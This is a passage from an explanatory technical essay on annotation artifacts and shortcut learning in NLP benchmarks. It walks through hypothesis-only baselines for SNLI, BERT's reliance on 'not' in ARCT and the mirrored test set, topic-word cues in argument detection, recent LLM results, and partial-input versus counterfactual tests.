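Workers left similar traces in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the false sentence was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

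Two teams trained classifiers on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions or other texts they were based on. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program that counts words and pairs of words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. Both also tried MultiNLI, a later dataset with texts of many kinds. These are the scores in percent:

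| Dataset | Always the most common answer | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues looked for the words responsible by calculating how often sentences containing a given word had each label. All 52 sentences with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of the 31 with "no". Some words that aren't negations, such as "sleeping" and "cat", were also strong signs of a contradiction. "Sleeping" is an easy way to contradict a caption about any activity, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that "cat" signals a contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs.

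Unlike "not" in ARCT, which is common but less reliable, "nobody" is a highly reliable cue for contradiction in SNLI but a rare one. According to Gururangan and colleagues, each of the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI occurs in only 0.1% to 3.2% of them, so together the five cover at most about 6%. The classifiers must have combined many weak cues, including some for the other two labels. Sentences that follow from the caption tend to be short and contain general words like "animal" and "outdoors", while those that are only possibly true tend to be longer and add a purpose or a cause.

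SNLI's workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample of a true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a sample of a possible one. The sample contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contained no negation, so the workers seem to have come up with "nobody" and "no" themselves.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three stronger networks that read both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI, but only 72.7% on the items that their one-sentence classifier got wrong. The drop suggests that the network relied partly on the same cues as the classifier, although these items may also be harder for other reasons. It still did far better on them than guessing among three answers would, so it must also have compared the sentences.

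GIST, which won the ARCT competition, was first trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Habernal and colleagues suggested, based on its success, that outside knowledge may be key to the task. GIST could also have learned patterns involving negation from those datasets, but a simple preference for "not" would hardly have helped on ARCT's test set.

Poliak and colleagues compared ten datasets, which gives some indication of whether the writing itself creates the cues. SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which workers had written sentences to fit a label, showed the largest gains relative to always giving the most common answer. In five others, people had only judged pairs that researchers had put together by other means. The one-sentence network gained nothing on three of these and 5 to 7 points on the other two. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the network still gained 21 points on one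 that a program had generated from templates. Its sentences included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a reader can judge true or false without the context.

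## What BERT used when it chose between two warrants

Counting words in ARCT's warrants shows only which cues a network could have used. To find out which ones BERT used, Niven and Kao trained it on the task, then trained it again with parts of each item removed. Finally, they tested it on a set in which every item also appeared with the opposite claim.

### Two scores and a comparison

In this setup BERT never reads the two warrants together. It reads the reason and the claim as one piece of text and a single warrant as a second piece, and produces a list of numbers that represents both. A final layer reduces the list to one score, z. The network does the same for the other warrant, with the same internal settings, and picks the warrant with the higher score. Its confidence in the first warrant is

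p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

The choice depends only on the difference between the two warrants' scores, so the claim and the reason can affect it only if they raise one score more than the other. A "not" in one warrant can raise that warrant's score whatever the argument is about.

Niven and Kao had already scored warrants separately in their 2018 competition system. They pointed out that this doubles the number of training examples and keeps a network from linking a feature to the first or second position. The network can still use cue words, however, because a cue can raise a warrant's score in either position.

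ARCT has only 1,210 training items, which is very few for BERT Large, with its roughly 340 million adjustable numbers. Niven and Kao trained it 20 times with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Each run went through the training data up to 20 times, and they kept the version from each run that did best on the validation set. Five of the 20 runs failed to train, scoring close to 50% on the validation and test sets and not much better on the training items.

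The results on the 444 test items, in percent, were:

| Network | Best run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 77.0 | 71.2 | 67.1 |
| BERT Base (a smaller version) | 68.5 | 65.1 | 62.3 |
| Word vectors, ignoring word order | 59.5 | 56.9 | 56.4 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 59.2 | 55.2 | 55.2 |

People without training in reasoning averaged 79.8%, and people with such training averaged 90.9%. Only BERT's best run came within three points of the untrained people, the result it became known for. Its median run was almost nine points behind them. Picking the best of 20 runs by test score also exaggerates how well another run would do. The mean is too low because it includes the five failed runs, and without them it rises to 71.6%. About 71% is therefore a fair figure for BERT, the same score as GIST, which won the 2018 competition.

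### Taking away the argument

Niven and Kao then trained new networks on parts of the items. No network in the last three rows has a complete argument to match with a warrant.

| What BERT Large read | Best run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0 | 71.2 | 67.1 |
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 | 53.2 |

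"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" accounts for BERT's 77% accuracy by adding up results from the best runs. BERT scores 71.2% with the warrants alone, the reason adds 3.8 points, and the claim adds 2.0, for a total of 77.0%. The paper concludes that cues in the data explain all of BERT's performance.

The sum matches the full-input result only for the best runs. With medians, the reason lowers the score by 10.1 points and the claim lowers it by 17.2, so the sum is 40.2%, while the median for the full input is 71.2%. With means, the sum is 47.6%, while the full input scores 67.1%.

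The low medians probably come from failed training, since more input can hardly contain less information. When the network read the claim and the warrants, its best run scored 73.2% but its median run only 50.3%, so at least half of those runs must have learned next to nothing. The best runs of the four setups are the luckiest results from groups with very different failure rates, and the differences between them are small. The best score was 3.8 points (17 test items) higher with the reason and 2.0 points (9 items) higher with the claim. Among successful runs with the full input, the standard deviation was about 4 points.

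Even if the gains were reliable, adding them would be valid only if the 17 items and the 9 items didn't overlap. Niven and Kao don't compare the networks item by item, so some items could be in both groups.

Some of what a network can learn from partial input may also not be a spurious cue. A reason often reveals the missing claim, and some right warrants are more plausible than the wrong ones. In the item about Google, the right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, which is true. If the workers tended to write plausible right warrants, a network with some general knowledge could beat guessing without using "not". Niven and Kao did not ask people to choose when shown only the warrants, which would have indicated how much plausibility helps.

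A more cautious calculation compares only the first two rows. At the median, BERT scored 21.2 points above guessing with the full input and 17.5 points above guessing with the warrants alone, so the warrants were enough to produce 83% of its margin. The figure is 79% for the best runs and 91% for the means. These shares are large, but the claim and the reason may still have contributed something.

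The warrants alone were enough to account for the accuracy of the two simpler networks. The network that ignores word order had a median accuracy of 57.2% with only the warrants and 56.9% with the full input. The LSTM's medians were 54.7% and 55.2%.

### Beyond "not"

Picking the warrant with "not" scores only 51.5% on the test set, so BERT must have used something else to reach 71%. Niven and Kao looked at the items that were easy for each network and found that BERT depended less on "not" than the simpler networks did. They infer that BERT had learned when to ignore the word and rely on other cues, including subtle combinations of words.

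The paper gives no figures for this comparison, which can also be interpreted another way. A network that followed the argument would also ignore "not" when the word pointed to the wrong warrant. To decide between the two interpretations, we need a test in which no cue in the warrants, however subtle, helps the network choose.

### The mirrored test set

ARCT's design makes such a test possible, because negating the claim turns the wrong warrant into the right one:

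| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | It is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Other search engines do not redirect to Google | Every other search engine does |
| Wrong warrant | Every other search engine redirects to Google | The others do not |

Niven and Kao added a copy of this kind for every item, doubling the test set to 888 items. Most of the opposing claims already existed elsewhere in the data, and a native English speaker wrote the rest by negating the original claims. The method resembles the one used to balance VQA, except that it changes the claim instead of the photograph.

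*NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a Gradient article about the paper, calls the example unfortunate because it depends on a strange use of "redirect to", meaning something like using Google's search results. Readers who take the phrase in its everyday sense may not see at once why the second argument works. The article's title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

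Any rule that reads only the warrants scores exactly 50% on this set. Each original item has a copy with the same two warrants but the opposite correct answer. The rule has the same input both times, so it picks the same warrant, which is right in one version and wrong in the other.

Guessing doesn't help, because a rule that picks A with probability p can expect p right answers on the original and 1 − p on the copy, which again add up to one. The proof also covers rules that read the reason, which is the same in both versions, and rules that combine any number of words in any way. It requires only that the order of the warrants has no effect on the choice, and BERT meets this condition here because it scores each warrant separately.

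BERT Large's scores on the mirrored test set, in percent, were:

| What BERT Large read | Best run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 53.3 | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Warrants only | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Reason and warrants | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 51.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

The second and third rows should be exactly 50%. They are off by one or two items, perhaps because the wording of a few copies differs slightly from the original. In the first row, which is the important one, BERT saw the whole argument, and its median run got about four more items right than a rule that ignores the claim would. Its best run got 29 more, but the best of 20 sets of random guesses would also be expected to reach about 53%.

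This is much better evidence than the sum of the best runs' scores, which depends on which runs happened to go well. It comes from networks that read complete items, so it doesn't require combining the scores of networks trained on different inputs. The best run, the median and the mean all lead to the same conclusion, and a proof justifies the comparison with 50%.

To get 71% of the original items right but only 50.5% of the whole set, BERT would have to get only about 30% of the copies right. It would mostly be choosing the same warrants for the copies as for the originals, even though each claim had been replaced by its opposite.

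### How a network could still score above 50%

Niven and Kao trained these networks on the original items and used mirrored items only for validation and testing. (The caption of their results table says that the training items were mirrored too. That must be a slip, because the text says otherwise, and a footnote reports better results for networks that did train on mirrored items.)

According to the footnote, such networks score above 50%, but only because they learn which words in claims go with which words in warrants. For example, a network could pick the warrant with "not" if the claim contains "not", and the warrant without it otherwise. This rule gets both versions of the Google item right without using any information about monopolies. The proof doesn't cover this rule, because the rule uses the claim. A score of 50% on the mirrored set therefore means that the claim didn't help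 the network choose, but a higher score doesn't prove that the network understood the argument.

The footnote gives no scores and leaves the details to a later paper, so the explanation is hard to judge. When Habernal and colleagues doubled their training data in the same way, their smaller networks did no better than guessing on the original test set, but BERT apparently could learn to use the claim once the warrants alone no longer predicted the answer. It may have matched words, followed some of the arguments, or both.

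There is also a way for a network to know something about an argument and still score 50%. Suppose the network's preference between two warrants is the sum of two parts. The first part, s, comes from the words in the warrants and favours the original's right warrant if it is positive. The second part, u, comes from the argument and favours whichever warrant fits the claim. Then the network is right

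- about the original if u + s > 0
- about the copy if u − s > 0

and it gets both right only if u is larger than s, ignoring the sign of s. With s = 2 and u = 1, the totals are 3 and −1, so the network gets the original right and the copy wrong. The argument pushed it in the right direction both times, but the cue was stronger. If this happened on every item, the score would be exactly 50%.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their test shows only that whatever BERT had learned about arguments almost never outweighed the cues, which were strong because BERT had been trained on the original items. Testing BERT without that training would help show whether it had learned nothing about arguments or had learned something that the cues outweighed.

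### BERT and its successors without training on ARCT

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran such a test. They joined the reason, one warrant and the claim into a single sentence, then did the same with the other warrant. For each sentence they calculated the average log probability of its words according to the model:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(word | its context)

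For BERT, the context of a word is the rest of the sentence on both sides, with the word itself hidden, while for models such as GPT-2 it is only the words before it. The sentence with the higher score counts as the model's answer. The models had been trained on large amounts of text but not on ARCT, so they could not have learned from its training items that "not" often marks the right warrant.

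Zhou and colleagues call the original data ARCT1 and the mirrored data ARCT2. These are the scores of five of their nine models, in percent:

| Model | ARCT1 (original) | ARCT2 (mirrored) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| BERT Large | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| XLNet Large | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa Base | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa Large | 54.3 | 59.9 |

All nine models did better on the mirrored set than on the original items, whereas BERT did worse on it after training. Five of the nine scored below 50% on the original items. These five may have favored the wrong warrants as more natural sentences, for instance because those contain "not" a little less often. Mirroring cancels any such preference, so any remaining accuracy above chance must come from the claim.

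For BERT Large, 1.7 points remain. So BERT did little better than guessing on mirrored items both with and without training on ARCT, which makes it less likely that the cues were hiding a real ability. Choosing the more probable sentence is a crude test, though, and might miss abilities that a model has. With that reservation, Niven and Kao's conclusion seems about right for BERT, at least as they trained it.

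This finding doesn't extend to all networks of this kind. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on much more text (160 gigabytes). RoBERTa Large scored 59.9% on the mirrored set without any training on the task. If that set has 888 items, a score about ten points above 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of those ten points could still come from words that often occur together in claims and warrants.

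Zhou and colleagues also found reason to doubt the depth of the models' knowledge. They took items from three tests, including ARCT, and changed a few words in each to produce a closely related item, often one with the opposite answer. A model counted as consistent on a pair if it got both versions right or both wrong, which random guessing would achieve half the time. RoBERTa Large was consistent on 29% of the pairs when the change added words, 33% when it deleted words and 44% when it replaced them. The models tended to give the same answer after the correct one had changed, much as the trained BERT had.

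Systems from the 2018 competition did no better. António Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) rebuilt some of them in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* and ran them on the revised data, where they scored below the random baseline. A system that read only the warrants and ignored their order would have scored exactly 50%. The shortfall must therefore come from using the claim or the order in a way that didn't help, though if it was small it may just be noise.

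Human accuracy on the mirrored items is unclear. Zhou and colleagues list 90.9% for both versions, but people with training in reasoning got that same score on the original items, so the researchers presumably reused it instead of testing people again. The workers who built ARCT had checked that only one warrant fits the original claim, but reversing the claim can make an argument awkward, as the Google example shows, so people might do somewhat worse on the mirrored items.

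### Scores from 2026

Recent models do far better on the original items. Ajjour and colleagues gave the task to several large language models without training them on it. The models saw the title and a description of the debate, the reason, the claim and both warrants together. The scores are F1 scores, which are close to accuracy when, as here, both answers are about equally common:

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
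|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22B | 65.2 | 77.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 87.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.5 | 90.8 | 54.9 |

The last column understates what the models can do. Answers could be at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and if a model had not given a usable answer by then, the evaluation program picked an answer at random. Across all the argument-reasoning tasks in the benchmark, Qwen3-32B failed to finish 78% of its answers in this mode.

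Even with no examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored more than nine points higher than BERT's best run. A shortcut like BERT's is unlikely to explain this, because the model had no training items from which to learn that "not" is a cue, and the cue would hardly have helped on this test set. But the score could have other explanations. ARCT has been public since 2018, so its items may be in the text these models trained on. A large model has also learned many facts about the world and could sometimes pick the more plausible warrant without using the claim.

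Training on the task raises the scores of much smaller models to a similar level. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on ARCT, and it reached 91.7% accuracy, slightly above the 90.9% of trained people. A second version, which first learned to rewrite arguments as lists of premises, including unstated ones, with a conclusion, scored 92.6%.

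The extra practice helped a 4-billion-parameter model more, raising its score from 86.5% to 90.8%. Although ARCT asks models to find an unstated premise, this gain may not show that the model uses the argument, because practice with ordinary free-form analyses of the same arguments gave 90.2%, only two or three test items fewer. Some of the practice arguments also came from the same *New York Times* debate section as ARCT, so the topics may overlap.

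Ryu and colleagues list 4,840 training items for ARCT, exactly four times the original 1,210, but do not explain the number. They may have included each item with both claims and with the warrants in both orders, which would produce four versions. If so, no word in the warrants could have predicted the answer during training, and the model would have had to use the claim.

Neither study reports a score on the mirrored test set. A model that scores 92.6% on the original items could score anywhere from 46% to 96% on the full set, depending on how it does on the copies. A score near the bottom of that range seems very unlikely for a model that does well without any training on ARCT, but BERT's 77% also looked like progress in understanding arguments until Niven and Kao reversed the claims.

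## Finding argumentative sentences by their topic words

Argument detection is the task of deciding whether a single sentence states an argument. Feger and colleagues describe the typical form of an argument as "X should Y, because Z". "We should reduce plastic use, because it minimizes ocean pollution" fits this form, and would still be an argument if it were about homework and grades. "How much plastic ends up in the ocean?" is on the same topic but doesn't argue for anything. A network that has learned to recognise the structure should therefore find arguments on topics it has never encountered.

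### "Should" as a sign of a claim

Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, tested this for claims, the statements that arguments try to support. They used six datasets in which people had marked the claims in texts such as student essays, blog comments and Wikipedia discussions. They trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others.

Only 5 to 30% of the sentences in these datasets contain a claim, so a program that always answered "no claim" would have high accuracy. Daxenberger and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For each label,

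F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of sentences given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of sentences that should have the label that were given it. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the average F1 over the labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing scored about 50.

A convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words, averaged 66.4 when the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, it averaged 55.0, only 5 points above guessing.

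On a dataset of 112 very short texts, each with one argument, a one-word rule beat a network trained on another dataset. The rule, which labels every sentence containing "should" as a claim, scored 76.1. The network scored at most 68.7 when trained on another dataset, and 78.6 when trained on these texts. Only about half of the claims in a sample from this dataset contained "should", so the rule must miss many claims.

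Daxenberger and colleagues conclude that the essence of a claim in their datasets is "not much more than a few lexical clues". "Should" is a reasonable clue because a recommendation is a kind of claim, but it was much less useful in the other five datasets. It also appears in sentences that aren't labelled as arguments, such as the question "Should governments spend more money on improving roads and highways?" in one student essay.

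### Guns, wages and uniforms

Much of the later work used the UKP corpus, which has 25,492 sentences on eight disputed topics, including gun control, school uniforms and the minimum wage. Each sentence is labelled as an argument for, an argument against, or no argument. Researchers usually train a network on seven topics and test it on the eighth, so that it can't succeed just by learning the vocabulary of the test topic.

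*Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) reported signs that networks rely on topic words. Of 100 arguments that one network missed, 61 did not mention the topic explicitly. Adding sentences on the test topic to the training data helped the networks find more arguments, but also made them mistake more non-arguments for arguments.

In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) trained a BERT network on seven topics at a time and used LIME to look for the words responsible for its answers. LIME creates many altered versions of a sentence (500 here), records how the network's answer changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. For each topic, they added up each word's weights over many sentences and sorted the top 20 words by hand.

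For gun control, the list included "guns", "criminals", "background" and "checks", but no words typical of arguments in general, such as "if" or "because". Jakobsen and colleagues write that 62.5% of the top words were topic words. Their published lists don't support that figure, since they put only 53 of about 160 words in this category, or a third. But the lists contain just 19 argument words, so topic words still outnumber them by almost three to one. (Adding up weights also favours frequent words, which is probably why "the" and "is" appear on most of the lists.)

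Jakobsen and colleagues then trained networks that could not use topic words. They replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a placeholder, leaving mostly function words such as "if" and "the". In another version they kept 67 content words that occur in all eight topics, such as "believe", "found" and "money". They also tested on sentences from two other datasets, one drawn from Wikipedia articles on 50 topics and one from online debates about vaccination. The macro F1 scores were:

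| What the network read | New UKP topic (three labels) | Wikipedia (two labels) | Vaccination (two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 64.2 | 65.6 | 50.4 |
| Function words and 67 shared words | 50.1 | 67.0 | 56.9 |
| Function words only | 48.1 | not reported | not reported |

Within UKP, removing the words lowered the network's score by about 14 points. Some of the removed words were legitimate cues, such as "murder" or "safer", which a network needs to determine which side a sentence takes. On the other two datasets, the network with fewer words did better, although it lacked most of the vocabulary that carries a sentence's meaning. What the full network had learned from topic words seems to have helped mainly on related topics. Even the better scores were far below the 81.3 and 85.6 that a network reached after also training on these datasets.

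The cue here is harder to isolate than the single word "not" in ARCT because it is spread over many topic words. Removing "gun" would leave "criminals" and "checks", and a network trained on another topic would rely on different words. Among the 200 content words with the highest weights for each topic, only "cost" appeared in as many as four of the eight topics.

### Seventeen datasets

Feger and colleagues reviewed 52 datasets and extended the test to 17 English ones, with about 345,000 sentences in total. From each dataset they drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments, and used 60% of these for training. Guessing would score about 50 on any of the test sets.

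The overlap between two datasets, a measure of their similarity, is the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in either. Function words overlap by more than 73%, but whole vocabularies overlap by only 7 to 36% because the content words are largely distinct. Part of this difference is inevitable, since English has few function words and many content words. Still, few of the content words a network relies on in one dataset will appear in another.

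The study compared four networks: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and WRAP. WRAP had extra training, designed for Twitter, in telling whether a text draws an inference or only gives information. When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best of the four averaged 79. When they came from different datasets, even the best network scored below 79 in 97% of cases, below 65 in 62%, and below 50 in 8%. Exceptions included BERT's score of 82 on medical abstracts after training on papers about sustainable development.

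Feger and colleagues also removed function words and punctuation, about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The table gives the best score of the four networks on some of the datasets, with training and test sentences from the same one:

| Dataset | All words | Without function words |
|---|---|---|
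| AEC (online debates) | 96 | 59 |
| ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | 89 | 87 |
| UKP | 79 | 78 |
| PE (student essays) | 78 | 73 |
| FINARG (company earnings calls) | 68 | 69 |
| WTP (Wikipedia discussions) | 65 | 58 |
| Average of all 17 | 79 | 73 |

On average, the networks kept more than three quarters of their margin over guessing without "should", "because" or any other word that usually gives an argument its structure. AEC is the exception because its labels depend on five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". Removing function words deletes most of these cues, and the score falls to 59. The networks can therefore learn to use such words when the labels depend on them.

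The remaining words aren't all topic words. A person might also guess that "increase routes people transport easily" comes from a proposal. Feger and colleagues never removed the content words, so their test cannot show how well the networks would do with structure alone. Jakobsen and colleagues tested structure alone, but only on networks trained on UKP.

### Shortcuts or different definitions

A network could also score badly on a new dataset because that dataset defines "argument" differently, a possibility Feger and colleagues raise themselves. In the short texts used by Daxenberger and colleagues, "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere" is a claim, but under UKP's rules it would not be an argument, because it gives no reason. A network that had learned UKP's definition perfectly would therefore lose points on the short texts even if it used no shortcuts.

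Scores across datasets can't show whether a network does poorly because it relies on topic words or because the datasets define arguments differently, since the words and the definition change together. Feger and colleagues point out that their networks missed arguments (22% of all sentences) more often than they labelled non-arguments as arguments (13%), and suggest that differing definitions contribute to this. But a network that relies on familiar topic words would also miss arguments about unfamiliar topics.

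Removing function words within each dataset separates the two explanations, because the labels stay the same and a change of definition cannot affect the result. Content words alone are enough for most of the score on a familiar dataset, which makes a shortcut likely. The experiment does not show how much of the drop on other datasets comes from the shortcut and how much from the labels.

To measure that, researchers could label the same sentences under several definitions. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026*, a competition that builds on this work, has three versions of a Twitter test set. Two appear to apply the guidelines of other datasets, one of student essays and one of US presidential debates. If all three versions contain the same tweets, differences between a network's scores would come only from the definitions.

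### What more training recovered

Feger and colleagues tried to improve the results on new datasets by training each network on 16 datasets and testing it on the seventeenth. These are the average scores, before and after removing function words:

| Network | Trained on one dataset | Without function words | Trained on 16 datasets | Without function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 61 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
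| BERT | 58 | 56 | 64 | 61 |
| RoBERTa | 57 | 57 | 65 | 62 |
| DistilBERT | 56 | 55 | 63 | 62 |

(The averages for one dataset include the 17 cases in which training and test sentences came from the same dataset, so the true scores on new datasets are slightly lower.)

Joint training raised the scores by 5 to 8 points, but the best network for each dataset remained about 12 points below the best score after training on that dataset. Part of the gain may come from having 16 times as many training sentences, but RoBERTa had also apparently begun to use some of the words that different datasets share. Removing function words lowered its score by 3 points after joint training and not at all after training on one dataset.

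WRAP lost the most when function words were missing, which suggests that its extra training had taught it to use them. The losses were small for all four networks, but so were their margins over guessing. BERT's drop from 58 to 56 erased about a quarter of its margin, and WRAP's drop from 61 to 56 erased nearly half.

A good part of WRAP's lead after joint training comes from one dataset, a set of tweets called TACO. WRAP, which was designed for Twitter, scored 76 on it, compared with 65 for the next best network. Without TACO, WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa shrinks from about 1.3 points to 0.7.

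### Large language models on the same task

Large language models can look for arguments without training on any of these datasets, so they cannot learn one dataset's topic words from its labels. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the UKP sentences, asking whether each sentence was an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or not an argument. GPT-5.2 got 78.0% right on average over four differently worded prompts. Taking a vote among the answers to the four prompts raised its score to 80.4%, and the openly available gpt-oss-120b reached 82.1% with the same method.

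Pietroń and colleagues compare these scores with 33.3% for random guessing. Always answering "no argument" would be a better baseline, since 56% of the sentences are not arguments. GPT-5.2 scores about 22 points above that.

The models' most common mistake was to classify sentences as arguments when people had labeled them neutral. Whether the models classified these sentences as support or opposition depended on the topic. For the death penalty, 43.2% of the errors made by three leading models were neutral sentences classified as opposition. One such sentence described defects in death-penalty laws that later reforms had barely changed. For marijuana, the most common error was to classify a neutral sentence as support for legalization.

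Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with a usual position. In UKP, arguments against the death penalty are more than twice as common as arguments for it, so a model that labeled arguments on this topic as opposed by default would often be right. The two sides are about equally common for marijuana, so that explanation doesn't work there. Removing words from the sentences, as Feger and colleagues did, would test the idea directly, but Pietroń and colleagues did not try this.

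Some of the errors may be mistakes in the original labels. An annotator rechecked 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's labels differed from the original ones, and judged GPT-5.2's label correct for 87. Correcting those labels would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on that topic from about 78% to 82%, assuming the original labels it matched were all correct. Nearly half of the 442 sentences were borderline, so the definition of an argument is again part of the problem.

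Ajjour and colleagues found much lower scores on a stricter task, marking exactly which parts of a web text belong to an argument. GPT-4.1 scored 21.2 without training. Mistral-22B scored 27.0 after training on this task, but 16.7 after training only on the benchmark's other tasks. All eight models they trained did worse on this task after training on the others than after training on the task itself, by 0.3 to 12.3 points. A marked passage counts only if it matches the human one exactly, so the scores understate how often the models found roughly the right place.

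## What a score on reduced input shows about a network's rule

The "color" test and the half-question test gave reduced input to networks already trained on complete questions. The question-only VQA network and the warrants-only BERT were new networks trained without the rest of the input. These two designs support different conclusions, so the four results do not all show that a network needs only part of its input.

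Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why neither design reveals which rule the full network follows. A new network's score describes the data rather than the full network. Cutting the original network's input tests the right network, but on inputs unlike those it was trained on. If its answer stays the same, it may have relied on the remaining words in the full input too, or it may just respond to unfamiliar input that way.

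| What the network gets | Network | What a high score shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and "color" | trained on full questions | it can answer when the other words are missing | whether it uses "color" the same way in a full question |
| Photograph and half the question | trained on full questions | its answer often settles early | whether it ignores the later words or they just confirm the answer |
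| Question only | new | questions predict many answers | whether a network that also gets the photograph uses it |
| Warrants only | new | warrants predict many answers | whether BERT ignores the argument when it has one |

The half-question test is less artificial than the "color" test, because an LSTM reading the full question reaches the same internal state at the halfway point. But in the 2015 design the classifier received only the state after the last word, so it was never trained to answer from an earlier one.

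### Cues that a reduced-input test misses

A low score on reduced input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of cues. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with two altered versions of SNLI, the dataset in which a sentence follows from a photo caption, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they copied every item three times, once with each label, and replaced the caption with the name of the label. A network that reads only the sentence gets each sentence with three different right answers, so it can't do better than one in three, even though it could copy the answer if it also read the text that replaced the caption.

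Training a network on the captions alone would expose this trick. In the other version, Feng and colleagues therefore split the label into two code words, one added to the caption and one to the sentence:

| | B in the sentence | D in the sentence | F in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the caption | follows | neither | contradicts |
| C in the caption | contradicts | follows | neither |
| E in the caption | neither | contradicts | follows |

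Every row and every column contains each label once, so the two code words together determine the answer, but it can't be predicted from either one alone. If the items consist only of these code words, a network that reads just one part will do no better than guessing, while one that reads both can score 100% by memorising nine combinations.

The real SNLI data contain weaker patterns of this kind. BERT scored 70.1% with only the sentence, 74.6% with the last noun of the caption added, and 88.3% with the full caption. For the sentence "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" changed the answer from "follows" to the correct "contradicts", presumably because children in captions tend to smile at cameras. A person who knew about the camera might make the same guess, so Feng and colleagues seem too strict when they consider such a noun useless to a person. Still, a test on the sentence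 alone could not have found the pattern.

### Networks that could ignore the context

A network may also leave a cue unused. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person with flawed examples. A person who never sees the captions has to rely on cues in the sentences, but one who sees both may still learn to do the task properly.

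They tested this on RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI with the sentence alone and 91% with the caption. They chose test items answered correctly by a simpler model, either a RoBERTa that read only the sentence or a program that counted words and short phrases in both texts. Then they rewrote the caption so that the right answer changed, and left the sentence unchanged. One sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", and the original caption had the girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new caption, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the sentence now follows. A network that relied only on the sentence would keep its old answer and get these items wrong.

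The full RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, so it must have used the captions. The word-counting program got only 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 items from a related task, in which new information makes a statement more or less likely, and RoBERTa got about 75% of those right.

RoBERTa still relied on the cues to some extent, so the title's "but they don't" is a little too strong. When the right answer changed from "neither" to "follows", the network's accuracy was only 42%, against 76% to 90% for the other five kinds of change. This may be because workers often added purposes and causes to "neither" sentences, and the network continued to treat these as signs of "neither". The cues account for less than the full drop from 91% to 73%, however, because some edited items were debatable. A second person labelled the edited items without seeing the intended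 answers, and the reported agreement corresponds to matching labels on about 85% of the SNLI items.

Elazar and colleagues automated this kind of test. They replaced one part of an item with the same part of a randomly chosen item, which usually left two unrelated texts, and counted how often the network changed its answer. On MultiNLI, where networks can learn a lot from the sentence alone, 12 networks changed an answer of "follows" or "contradicts" in only 47% to 82% of cases. In the rest, they kept that answer even though the texts were usually unrelated. On three datasets of questions about a passage, partial input was also enough for high scores, but the full networks changed their answers more than 95% of the time. A strong cue in the data therefore does not reliably show whether the full network depends on it.

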